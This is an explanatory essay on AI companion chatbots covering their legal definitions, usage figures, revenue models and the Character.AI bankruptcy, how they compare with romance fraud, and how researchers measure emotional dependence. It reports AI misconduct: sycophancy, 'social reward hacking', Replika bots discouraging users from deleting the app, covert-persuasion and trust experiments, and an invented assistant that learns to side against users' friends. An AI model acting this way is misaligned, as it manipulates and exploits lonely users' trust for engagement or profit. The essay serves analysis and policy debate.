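# Safeguards against dependency and exploitation in AI companions

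## What AI companions are and how they earn money

An AI companion is a chatbot that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. People treat companions as friends, romantic partners, mentors or confidants. Some use apps sold for this purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, and others use general assistants such as ChatGPT. Programs that imitate conversation go back to ELIZA in the 1960s, which followed scripted patterns, so users could easily notice its limits. Such limits are much harder to notice in large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. These models can hold long, open-ended conversations that adapt to what the user has said before, as Nguyen, Li and colleagues explained in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of chat histories donated by Replika and Character.AI users.

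Many users value an AI companion's comfort, constant availability and freedom from judgment, but they are also confiding in a commercial product. The company that offers the companion, called the operator, decides how it behaves, what it costs and what happens to the conversations. Operators can profit from the trust that users develop over weeks. Confidence fraud exploits the same kind of trust, so lawmakers and researchers have begun to ask what operators may do with it.

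### A definition that reaches general assistants

California adopted a legal definition of companion chatbots on October 13, 2025, when its governor signed SB 243. *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025) defines them as systems that people can talk to in ordinary language, that give adaptive, human-like responses, that can meet a user's social needs, and that can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The statute exempts bots that businesses use only for customer service, internal research and similar work. It also exempts video-game characters that can talk only about the game, and stand-alone voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir emotion in the user.

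Whether a system counts as a companion chatbot depends on what it can do. Unless a chatbot is exempt, its purpose does not decide the question, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. SB 1119, a follow-up bill on children's safety, keeps the same definition. In July 2026 the state Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection examined the bill and concluded in *Companion chatbots* (2026) that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can be companion chatbots too. Many such assistants speak in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and flatter their users. The committee added that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promoted ChatGPT's ability to "act like a friend".

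Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, reserve the term for systems that developers design for sustained social and emotional interaction, although they acknowledge that some users steer general assistants into relationships. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, draws a similar distinction between an assistant, which answers a question before the session ends, and a companion, which has a persistent character and remembers. This distinction has weakened now that assistants also have memory. New York's law, which is slightly older than California's, refers to a chatbot's ability to retain user history or start conversations unprompted. California's law contains neither condition, which makes it a little broader, as the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data policy, noted in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). The Forum also expects continuing uncertainty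 over general-purpose products because "sustain a relationship" is open to interpretation.

One person may use ChatGPT for spreadsheets while another, with the same subscription, talks to it every night about a divorce. A functional definition, based on what the product can do, counts it as a companion for both people, and so includes a great deal of ordinary office work. A definition based on marketing would exclude the second person's use entirely. If the concern is what a company can do with someone's trust, that exclusion is the worse mistake, so the functional definition is better.

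### The parts that make a relationship possible

AI companions run on language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict the next fragment of a word. The model produces a reply by making that prediction repeatedly.

A persona is the character the model plays. It is usually set out in a page or so of written instructions, hidden from the user, that give it a name, a temperament and a way of talking. It can be based on a real person, and Replika began as an attempt to recreate a dead friend as a chatbot. Users can choose a ready-made persona or write their own. Character.AI users have made millions of personas, including imitation parents, girlfriends and therapists, according to material in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

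Persistent memory lets the relationship continue from one day to the next. The software saves information from past conversations and supplies it to the model in later ones, so the companion can ask, for example, how a user's job interview went.

Voice makes the exchange feel more like a phone call. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a model that can speak, the company warned that a human-like voice could lead people to trust the system too much. It also noted that some early testers had used language that expressed a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together."

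Push notifications let the companion message users on their phones while the app is closed, starting conversations they had not planned to have.

Finally, developers can train a model on how people react to it. After the first round of training, they adjust the model using people's ratings of its answers. Raters tend to like agreement, so the model becomes sycophantic, meaning it confirms what users already believe or want. In December 2025, the attorneys general of 42 states wrote to the major developers that sycophantic output is a dark pattern, the legal term for a design that substantially impairs a user's autonomy or choice. Operators can also train on measures of engagement, such as minutes of use, messages and return visits, which can produce manipulation nobody intended.

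*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment in which 22 adults chatted for a month, about 75 hours in all, with a companion the researchers had built, called Day. Day combined a system prompt (the written instructions), a profile of each user and a conversational strategy that the participants did not know about. When Day kept digging into one subject, people took this as a sign of intention, and some felt pushed. When it said it was bored and changed the topic, they felt that it was taking over. One participant said, "It has a mind of its own." The researchers then showed everyone the prompts and the profiles. Some participants felt more in control afterwards, while others were disenchanted by seeing how Day worked. The sample is too small to show how common either reaction is, but instructions, stored notes and a good language model were clearly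 enough to give the impression of a mind with its own wishes.

### How many people use them

Nguyen and colleagues cite four figures for the United States. Among adults, 10% turn to chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among teenagers, 12% have sought emotional support or advice from one and 16% have chatted with one casually. All four figures match surveys by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation.

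The adult figures come from a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 5,119 people, conducted between February 17 and 23, 2026. Pew asked whether they "ever" used chatbots for each purpose, so the 4% who reported using them for companionship includes people who tried it once. About half of American adults do not use chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Among those who do, the shares double, to 8% for companionship and 20% for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that use for emotional support falls from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those over 64, and use for companionship from 7% to 1%.

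The teenage figures come from *How Teens Use and View AI*, which Pew published in February 2026 after surveying 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. The teenagers' 16% is for casual conversation and the adults' 4% is for companionship, a narrower category, so the two percentages can't be used to compare how likely each group is to have an AI friend.

Other surveys have found far higher numbers. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion, and the Assembly committee cites a figure of roughly half. Much of the gap probably comes from how the questions were worded. Pew asked teenagers what they had used chatbots for, whereas a survey that asks whether they have ever used a type of product also counts those who were only curious or wanted a game. Pew's wording is more useful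 for estimating how many people look to a chatbot for support.

Companion apps have far fewer users than general assistants. In Pew's adult survey, 44% used ChatGPT and 3% used Character.AI. ChatGPT passed one billion monthly app users worldwide by June 2026, according to an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported in TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026) examines a sworn declaration made to a bankruptcy court in October, in which Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, said it had about 12 million monthly users. A tenth of adults seek emotional support from chatbots, so most of this must happen outside Character.AI, and much of it presumably happens on products that aren't sold as companions.

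Yet users of the smaller app spend an average of about 120 minutes a day on it, according to Adams. It is unclear from the declaration whether that average dates from before or after the company began barring under-18s from open-ended chats in October 2025.

Neither the surveys nor the minutes show whether a given user is in trouble, and three words help to keep the possibilities apart.

- Attachment is a felt bond with a companion, such as affection for it or grief at losing it.
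- Reliance is turning to an AI for emotional support, and is neutral in itself.
- Emotional dependence is reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's own judgment.

Nguyen and colleagues call dependence "emotional overreliance". They look for it in patterns of conversation rather than setting a cut-off for intensity, which would require deciding how much support is too much. When the companion app Soulmate closed, some users grieved as they would for a person. Their grief is good evidence of attachment but, like mourning a friend, does not by itself establish dependence.

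### Where the money comes from

An operator can earn money by charging users, showing them ads, or using the information they disclose. Character.AI is an unusually well-documented case because its parent company, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and had to disclose its finances to the court.

Subscriptions are the simplest source of income. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, reported that the c.ai+ plan cost $9.99 a month and gave subscribers priority at busy times, faster replies and voice calls with characters. By autumn 2026, paid plans started at $4.99, according to Tools.us.org's *Character.AI Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*. Monthly subscription revenue rose from about $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026.

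A company that charges a flat subscription fee for an AI companion makes money when users renew. A subscriber who talks for five hours a day pays the same as one who talks for ten minutes but costs more to serve, because computing costs rise with every conversation, as PYMNTS noted in *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). The company therefore has some reason to keep sessions short, but a stronger reason to make sure users would miss the companion if they cancelled.

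Operators can also sell single items, such as extra messages, pictures or a virtual gift for the companion. People are most likely to buy these on impulse when their feelings run high, and an operator with access to the conversation can tell when that is. To address this, the version of California's SB 1119 that the Assembly committee examined would require operators to prevent companions from soliciting gifts or other spending from children.

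Operators that sell advertising no longer benefit from short sessions. Each additional minute gives them more advertising space to sell, so they gain from long and frequent conversations as long as the advertisements earn more than the computing costs. Character Technologies introduced advertisements in its app in mid-2025. By Adams's account, they brought in about $0.5 million in July 2025 and about $2.5 million in August 2026, close to half of that month's total revenue of $5.3 million. Tools.us.org found that frequent interruptions by advertisements were among the main complaints in App Store reviews from October 2026.

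Even together, these sources fell far short of covering Character Technologies' costs. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and computing made up 45% of its costs. Its August revenue works out to about 44 cents per monthly user. Other operators may have healthier finances, but a company with losses like these will be tempted to get more money from every source of income it has.

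The remaining source of income is data, which is the least visible to users. Conversations can help to train a model or target advertisements, and they can pass to a new owner if the company is sold. A long, intimate record is presumably worth more than a short, guarded one, so companies that earn money this way have a reason to encourage disclosure. In the Character.AI bankruptcy, state attorneys general said that the data included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, according to Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman to advise on whether the company could sell user data and on what terms. The company replied that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer. The judge encouraged an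 appointment but did not require one, according to the anoni.net community's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

The auction ended at the start of December. A newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the company announcement *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, and the deal covers 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Because one price covers everything, outsiders cannot tell how much the buyer is paying for the conversations. State regulators were still opposing the sale on December 3, and a court hearing was due later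 that month.

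## What separates a companion from a long con

A long con is a fraud in which someone builds a relationship over weeks or months to exploit the victim's trust for money or some other gain. Romance fraud is the familiar example. Victims in Britain lost £94.7 million to it in one year, according to police figures cited in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025).

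Like con artists, companion operators build relationships and earn money from them. But most sell a real service that their users like, so anyone who calls the business a con should say which features of a con it shares.

### How a romance fraud runs

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines romance-baiting, a scam in which a false friend or lover steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. It draws on interviews with five victims and 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Most of the insiders were survivors of trafficking. The paper divides the scam into three stages, while Whitty's *Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam* divides dating fraud into five. This section uses seven smaller steps to make the comparison with companions easier.

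A scam worker first sends a text that seems to have gone to the wrong number, or writes from a fake profile on a dating site. In the first few chats, the worker finds out the target's name, age, job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then favours people who have money and seem lonely and trusting, and drops those who rarely answer or keep raising doubts.

The worker then sends the target personal messages every day for weeks or months, mirroring the target's interests and values. They exchange confidences, but the worker's are invented. One trafficked worker recalled being taught how to provide "emotional value". The worker also isolates the target, often starting early by suggesting that they move to an encrypted app for privacy, where the dating site's moderators can't see the conversation.

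Money comes up only after this. A senior member of the gang takes over and proposes a small investment on a website that the gang controls. The site displays a profit, and the victim can often withdraw some real cash, which makes the scheme look sound. Larger and more urgent requests follow. If the victim tries to leave with the money, the gang invents fees, freezes the account or claims a "system error" that another payment will supposedly fix. Whitty (2013) interviewed 20 victims for *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model* and proposed that near-wins help to keep people in the scam, because those who seem to have almost succeeded are reluctant to stop. Some victims lose their life savings and, in extreme cases, kill themselves (Asyalı et al., 2026, *Fake it till you make it*).

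Most of the work in this fraud is friendly conversation. Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff in one division of about 300 people did nothing but find targets and talk to them. All 34 insiders they interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish, translate and draft messages.

Romance-baiting messages look harmless when read one at a time. Researchers generated 250 week-long romance-baiting dialogues and ran them through three commercial moderation tools. None of the tools correctly identified any of the dialogues, although one of them, Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of tax scams in a parallel test. The few messages they flagged were innocent, such as one about rooting for someone's awkwardness.

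### The steps that a lawful companion shares

An AI companion involves the same daily attention and sharing of confidences as a long con, since these are what users come for. With a companion, however, the user starts the relationship and usually knows what the product is. No one selects users for their loneliness, although Kirk and colleagues note that loneliness often precedes a strong attachment to an AI.

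Isolation can happen without anyone planning it, since the conversations are private and take time the user might have spent with other people. A companion that spoke against the user's friends would be much closer to the fraudster's method. Requests for money of any size are lawful when the price is clear. Replika chatbots have tried to talk users out of deleting the app.

The steps alone therefore don't distinguish a companion from a long con. The two differ more clearly in what the customer receives. The victim of a romance fraud pays for a fake investment on the advice of an invented person, whereas a companion's subscriber gets the conversations the company promised. This means the subscription is not theft, but a company can deliver what it sold and still take unfair advantage of the buyer.

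### What it means to exploit trust

Exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them. In an early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation*, Alan Wertheimer pointed out that people can agree to a deal that exploits them, and even gain from it. His example is a hardware shop that raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 during a blizzard. The buyer is better off with the shovel than without it, but worse off than if the price had been fair.

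A fair sale is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, revised 2022) describes Wertheimer's answer. He considers a price fair if the goods would fetch it in a competitive market where neither side takes special unfair advantage of the other's decision-making capacity or vulnerable situation. John Locke made a similar point in 1661, when he wrote that a merchant who normally sells anchors for 100 pounds acts unjustly by charging the captain of a ship in distress 5,000.

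Trust can weaken a person in both of Wertheimer's ways. Trusting people check less, and attached people find it hard to go elsewhere. An operator exploits a user's trust, then, when it gains through that trust on terms that the user would refuse if they saw them clearly. The case against some companions runs as follows:

1. The operator cultivates the user's trust.
2. Trust lowers the user's scrutiny.
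3. The operator profits from the lowered scrutiny.
4. The user would refuse the terms if they saw them clearly.
5. So the operator exploits the user's trust.

Without the premise about refusal, the argument would imply that most family doctors act wrongly, since they also cultivate trust, face less scrutiny because of it and earn a living from it. In Wertheimer's view, a surgeon who saves a life for a reasonable fee exploits nobody, even if the patient had no alternative. Each of the four premises is open to a serious objection.

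### "Every good host wants guests to return"

A café owner who remembers what customers drink builds trust for profit, and nobody objects. Some companion companies are also open about wanting users' affection. Kirk and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive asking, of a companion that is always there and never criticises, "how can you not fall in love with that?"

Cultivating trust is innocent in itself, but an AI companion's users, unlike a café's customers, may have no comparable alternative. The philosopher Robert Goodin, whom Wertheimer cites in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, listed four conditions that make a dependency exploitable: the relationship is unequal, the weaker party needs something, only this supplier can provide it, and the supplier can freely decide whether to do so.

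Someone who has confided in one companion for a year nearly meets all four conditions, because no competitor has the same persona or memories. Kirk and colleagues count irreplaceability among the features of a close relationship and expect personalisation to strengthen it. On the first evening, the operator has about as much power over the user as a café owner has over a guest, but that power grows over the months. The operator does not have to use it, and could give some of it up, for instance by letting users take their stored memories to a competitor.

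### "The user knows it is software"

A victim of romance fraud believes in a lover who does not exist, whereas a companion's user usually knows that a language model writes the messages. The user's trust therefore doesn't seem to rest on a lie, and the user can presumably stay on guard.

Knowing that a companion is software protects people less than one might expect. Joseph Weizenbaum, the creator of ELIZA, recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after only a few exchanges with it. Users may also not know why a companion produces the messages it does.

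*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence over another person's decisions. Persuasion openly offers people reasons or incentives, and coercion leaves them only one acceptable option. People who are persuaded or coerced know what is happening to them, unlike people who are manipulated.

An influence can be hidden even when people can see the message. Smokers who notice a graphic warning on a cigarette packet assume that health officials want them to stop. If it emerged that the alcohol lobby had paid for the warnings to turn smokers into drinkers, Susser and colleagues argue, the public would rightly feel manipulated, because they had reasonably assumed a different purpose. A companion's "I missed you today" may work the same way if the user takes it as a friendly remark from the character but the operator put it there because it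 raises subscription renewals.

Other philosophers whom Susser and colleagues discuss do not think manipulation has to be hidden. Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. Marcia Baron counts applying pressure as manipulation, and Anne Barnhill counts even blatant guilt trips. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who recognises a guilt trip can weigh it like any other consideration, so a person who gives in has acted on a bad reason or been coerced, not been manipulated. The exploitation argument does not depend on who is right. A user who recognises a guilt trip and stays for another hour has still given the operator something because of their attachment, and one can still ask whether the terms were fair.

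Gressel and colleagues ran an experiment on how trust affects people's willingness to do what a chat partner asks. They told participants that they would be getting to know two people over WhatsApp, chatting with each for at least 15 minutes a day, and 22 participants completed the seven days. One partner was a trained human. The other was an agent running on two language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with added typing delays, small typos and check-ins after long silences. Both partners followed a daily agenda based on scammers' playbooks but kept the relationship platonic. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

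Ten participants (46%) complied with the language model, and four (18%) complied with the human. Participants also gave the model higher overall trust scores (p = 0.007, so chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One described its company as "almost addictive". When the model forgot a participant's name, a simple apology for being forgetful satisfied them.

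The sample was small and came mostly from a university. The human partners had only six hours of training and chatted as part of their ordinary jobs. They also recommended a puzzle app while the model recommended a productivity app, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the AI partner earned more trust and got more compliance, even though it used models that are now several generations old. The result fits the claim that trust lowers scrutiny, but the participants thought they were talking to a human.

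### Slow influence on people who know

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested people who knew they were using a chatbot. The researchers built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and paid participants to use it for four weeks, during which average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks.

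One group kept the ordinary assistant. Another had an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The third group kept the ordinary assistant, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero.

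The covert assistant had few chances to make its argument. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in its group to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. Even after they added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics, 40% never did. When the assistant did raise the subject, it wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But lack of opportunity doesn't fully explain the result, because the people whose earlier chats offered the most openings met more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, and their opinions moved no further.

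Participants with the covert assistant rated it as slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs and were less willing to keep using it, although they trusted it about as much.

Kirk and colleagues had warned that studies of single conversations may underestimate how persuasive an AI can be in a lasting relationship. For this policy question the opposite was true, and weekly surveys showed no sign of a gradual build-up. That is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot can gradually change its users' opinions without their noticing. The chatbot's instructions were deliberately restrained. A company whose chatbot argued harder would probably shift opinions more, but it would also be easier to catch. As Velez and colleagues point out, covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot says, so outsiders can test for it.

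The finding is less reassuring about a companion's influence over the relationship itself. Universal basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, while an operator that wants users to stay longer or renew can try to influence them every evening. Delaying a goodbye is also easier than changing someone's mind about economic policy. Romance fraudsters spend weeks building a friendship and then make their request openly, rather than relying on slow hints.

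### "Nobody intends harm"

A fraudster plans the theft from the first message, whereas the staff of a companion company may want to help lonely people. Susser and colleagues think manipulation requires intent. If they are right, a companion that learned harmful behavior by accident during training is not manipulating anyone.

An AI companion could exploit its users without anyone intending it to. Kirk and colleagues describe "social reward hacking", in which an AI system uses social cues to get short-term results that its training rewards, such as longer conversations, more disclosure or higher ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing. They think this may be most worrying when it is unintended, because people can at least recognise and guard against an outside attacker.

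Exploitation does not require a plan. Benjamin Ferguson, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, holds that one party exploits another when it gains unfairly and believes, or ought to have believed, that its gain wrongs the other. Slaveholders who sincerely believed in a natural hierarchy of races were still exploiters, because they neglected evidence they had against that belief. Similarly, if a company is wronging its users and keeps records of their conversations, it can't claim ignorance of the wrong for long.

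Susser and colleagues reach a similar position. Because it is hard to prove that manipulation has succeeded, they focus on "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

### "Adults may choose their comforts"

Adults spend money on many comforts that other people find foolish. Wertheimer mentions a strip club owner who said that if anyone was being exploited, it was the men who believed the dancer really liked them. But a customer who knows the dancer's affection is a fantasy, enjoys it and can afford it has no obvious complaint, and neither does a lonely person who pays for a nightly conversation with software.

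The exploitation argument is an objection only to the terms, not to that choice. Critics should not simply guess which terms users would refuse. When Yun and colleagues showed participants how Day worked, reactions were mixed. Operators could show their own users the terms and see how they react.

Asking users has a weakness, though, because a companion can change what its user wants over months, so a contented user may be expressing a preference that the product helped to form. Kirk and colleagues use the term "socioaffective alignment" for the task of fitting an AI system to human goals while the system and its user keep influencing each other. They ask, without claiming to have the answers, how to weigh immediate wishes against long-term good, how people can keep their choices their own, and how to balance AI companionship with human relationships. Still, dismissing every contented user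 as conditioned would be a mistake, because then no evidence could count in a product's favour.

A better question is what the user would have accepted before becoming attached. This question also covers users who understand a steep price rise and pay it anyway, like the buyer of the snow shovel. An attached user may do this even though they would probably have refused the higher price on the first day.

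Wertheimer argued in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a deal can be wrongfully exploitative while the state still has good reason to leave it alone. He saw a better case for intervening when people do not know that fairer terms are available, or when a supplier without competitors would offer fairer terms if the law forbade unfair ones. Both conditions can apply to someone attached to a companion that only one company can provide.

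### A test, applied to four invented products

Three questions help to tell a companion from a con:

1. Would the user agree if a stranger made the same request?
2. Would the user still agree if the operator displayed the purpose of the request beside it?
3. Would the user have accepted these terms on the first day, knowing how attached they would become?

If a user agrees to a companion's request but would refuse the same request from a stranger, the user is agreeing partly out of trust. That is normal between friends and harmless by itself. It becomes exploitation if the user would also object to the request's purpose if shown it, or would have refused the terms on the first day.

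Larkspur is a companion that costs $10 a month. Its price has never changed, and users who leave can take a copy of its memories. One subscriber talks to it for four hours every night. Larkspur is not a long con, because a stranger could sell the same subscription at the same price, its purpose is obvious, and the subscriber would have accepted the fee on the first day. Four hours a night may well be bad for this person, but the operator earns nothing from the extra hours and does nothing to prolong the conversations.

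Bramble, a free companion, recommends a particular mattress when a user complains of sleeping badly, and the manufacturer pays the operator a commission without the user's knowledge. The mattress is decent and sells at its usual price. Users who would ignore a stranger's advertisement listen to a companion they have told about months of bad nights. Some might still buy the mattress if a notice beside the recommendation disclosed the commission. The operator is exploiting the trust of those who would not, and it could stop by adding the notice.

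Osprey costs $8 a month for the first year, then $40 a month for users who want their companion to keep its memories of them. An email explains this plainly, and many users read it and pay, so the operator hasn't hidden what the charge is for. But few people would have signed up if they had known the price would rise fivefold once they had grown fond of the companion. Osprey fails because a year of memories has put its users in the position of Locke's captain.

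Sedge is a general assistant that isn't marketed as a companion. Its operator trains it to increase return visits. Over several months, it starts flattering users who confide in it and agreeing that their friends are unsupportive, and those users come back more often. No employee asked for this, but users would be unlikely to accept it if they were told why the assistant was siding against their friends. Sedge is a defective product until the operator could reasonably have discovered the pattern. Once complaints and usage data point to the problem, the operator is exploiting its users' trust while it leaves the training unchanged.

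## When reliance becomes dependence

Excessive reliance is fairly easy to identify in software that helps people make decisions. A doctor who accepts a program's wrong diagnosis without questioning it has relied on the program too much, and later test results can prove the diagnosis wrong. The same test doesn't work when a companion calms someone after a bad day, because there is no correct answer to compare the comfort with.

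Nguyen and colleagues look at the kind of reliance rather than the amount, because an hour a night may be sensible for someone newly bereaved and a bad sign in someone who used to spend that hour with friends. They consider whether the reliance is compulsive (the user keeps going back despite trying to stop), exclusive (the companion takes the place of other people) or autonomy-reducing (the user hands over judgments about their own feelings and life). These qualities also come in degrees, so borderline cases remain, but an outsider can at least find out whether someone has tried to stop and failed, or who makes their decisions.

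Exclusivity is the hardest of these qualities to judge. If a woman stops answering her friends because her companion is easier company, the companion has displaced people. A housebound man with no living relatives may also talk only to his companion, but because he has nobody else. He needs more human contact, and taking away the companion wouldn't provide it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that calling a pattern "overreliance" can carry assumptions about how people ought to seek support, and that this matters most for users with few alternatives.

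### Frequent use, affection, habit and addiction

How much someone uses a companion doesn't show whether they depend on it. A night porter may chat with one for three hours a shift because the work is dull, and never think of it on days off. Someone who uses one for ten minutes a week may still be dependent if they won't decide whether to visit their daughter until it has told them how they feel about her.

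Affection is a form of attachment, and a very fond user may still sleep well, see friends and ignore the companion's advice.

A habit is something people do automatically, such as saying goodnight to the companion before turning off the light. If the app is down one evening, a user with a habit notices but still goes to sleep, while a dependent user may be unable to settle. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, makes a similar distinction. It rates habitual checking and some discomfort without the AI as mild if the person still functions normally, and reserves "severe" for people who cannot function without it.

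Addiction is a clinical diagnosis with stricter conditions than dependence. Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-D12*, a questionnaire on dependency, that applying addiction criteria to chatbots could make adaptive behaviour look like an illness. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026), which tests a translation of that questionnaire, notes that clinical tools for addiction require relapse and a total loss of control. A user who lets an AI companion settle every quarrel with their partner may show neither and still depend on its judgment.

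### Signs of dependence in donated chats

Nguyen and colleagues used 44 papers to turn their definition into a list of 14 dependence-related behaviours that a reader can look for in a chat. They used another 69 papers, on harmful relationships between people and with AI, to list 35 harms. Keeping the lists separate let them check how often the behaviours and harms occurred together without assuming that one implied the other.

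The chats came from an earlier survey of 303 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, 167 of whom agreed to donate their conversations. The researchers excluded donations that consisted only of screenshots. They also excluded pure role-play, since a declaration of love in a story may belong to a fictional character. This left 114 conversations from 110 people aged 18 to 76. Each conversation is a whole donated chat history, which can span many sessions. Three to five team members labelled each one message by message and kept a label only if a majority agreed.

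At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 of the conversations (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of users' messages. The main behaviours and some telling rarer ones are below, with examples partly paraphrased from the chats and partly illustrative.

| Behaviour | Example | Conversations (of 114) |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | Asking about its "life as a spy" and offering to listen | 58 |
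| Sharing one's private life | Describing how hard it is when one's parents fight | 35 |
| Trusting its personal advice | Asking whether to end a relationship | 22 |
| Turning to it for comfort | Going back to it repeatedly to cope with stress | 16 |
| Letting it judge one's feelings | Asking whether one is "overthinking" a problem with a partner | 13 |
| Distress when it drops its role | Anger when it responds to news of a wife's affair by asking the user's name | 8 |
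| Claiming that it is irreplaceable | Saying that no friend understands as well | 5 |
| No longer needing other people | Saying that one has stopped wanting to talk to friends | 5 |
| Fear of losing it | "Sometimes I feel like you don't care if I come around anymore" | 2 |
| Compulsive return | Coming back after trying to quit | 1 |

The 63.2% figure is not a rate of dependence, since 62% of all the labels are for sharing one's private life or treating the AI as a companion, which are what people use companions for. Even the label that Nguyen and colleagues call "emotional dependence" covers turning to the AI for comfort, which is reliance.

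Four of the behaviours come closest to the definition: letting the AI judge one's feelings, calling it irreplaceable, no longer needing other people, and compulsive return. Between 13 and 24 of the 114 conversations (11% to 21%) contained at least one of them, depending on how much they overlap. Even this range is probably too high as an estimate of dependence among the donors, because asking a companion once to judge a quarrel doesn't make anyone dependent.

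The labels were also concentrated in a few conversations. Five of the 72 conversations contained 61% of all labelled messages, while the median conversation had four.

Twelve conversations (10.5%) contained a harm that the researchers could link to the AI. Negative emotions were the most common harm, followed by dependency. One woman, who said her companion had helped keep her alive, felt guilty for not making more time for it. Another user felt sad about confiding in an AI because there seemed to be nobody else.

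Some of these labels are debatable. When a chat made a user realise she shouldn't have mocked her boyfriend's interests, the researchers counted this as a negative emotion, although others might call it good advice. Dependency is also on the list of harms, so some of the overlap between dependence-related behaviour and harm comes from how the lists were written.

The donors were all English-speaking adult volunteers, and people who share their chats may differ from those who don't. Among the 63 donors whose files had usable dates, the median history covered two sessions and about a tenth of a day. Compulsion and withdrawal from friends usually take longer to develop, and much of the evidence for them is outside the chat, so their low counts are weak evidence of how common they are. The study also shows only that certain behaviours and harms occurred together. Experiments would be needed to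 test whether companion use causes dependence.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether software could detect the behaviours. They gave three open language models, Gemma 4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 4.7, one message at a time with up to five messages on either side, and asked whether the message showed a particular behaviour. To pass, a detector needed an F1 score of at least 0.70 and a good average across positive and negative cases. F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of flagged cases that are real.

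Twelve of the 14 behaviours had at least one detector that passed. The scores are probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the same chats to pick the best of several set-ups. The models found no cases of compulsive return or of no longer needing other people, which had only one and five examples respectively. Those are two of the four behaviours closest to the definition of dependence, so success on 12 of 14 does not mean that software can detect it.

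### What questionnaires add and miss

Researchers can also ask users directly, which can reveal things that never appear in a chat. Yankouskaya and colleagues tested their 12-statement questionnaire on 526 people in Britain, who rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Half the statements concern "instrumental dependency", such as feeling less confident about decisions without the AI.

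The other half concern "relationship dependency". They include statements about sharing details of one's private life, treating the AI as a real companion and feeling less alone because of it. Average ratings for these three ranged from 2.4 to 2.9, so people tended to disagree with them.

A high score for relationship dependency is better evidence of closeness than of dependence. Someone could agree with all three statements and still have a full social life and no trouble logging off. Yankouskaya and colleagues acknowledge that dependency in their sense does not necessarily indicate dysfunction. Four of the behaviours in Nguyen and colleagues' list have the same names as items that Yankouskaya and colleagues drafted, which may be one reason why ordinary closeness also counts for so much in that list.

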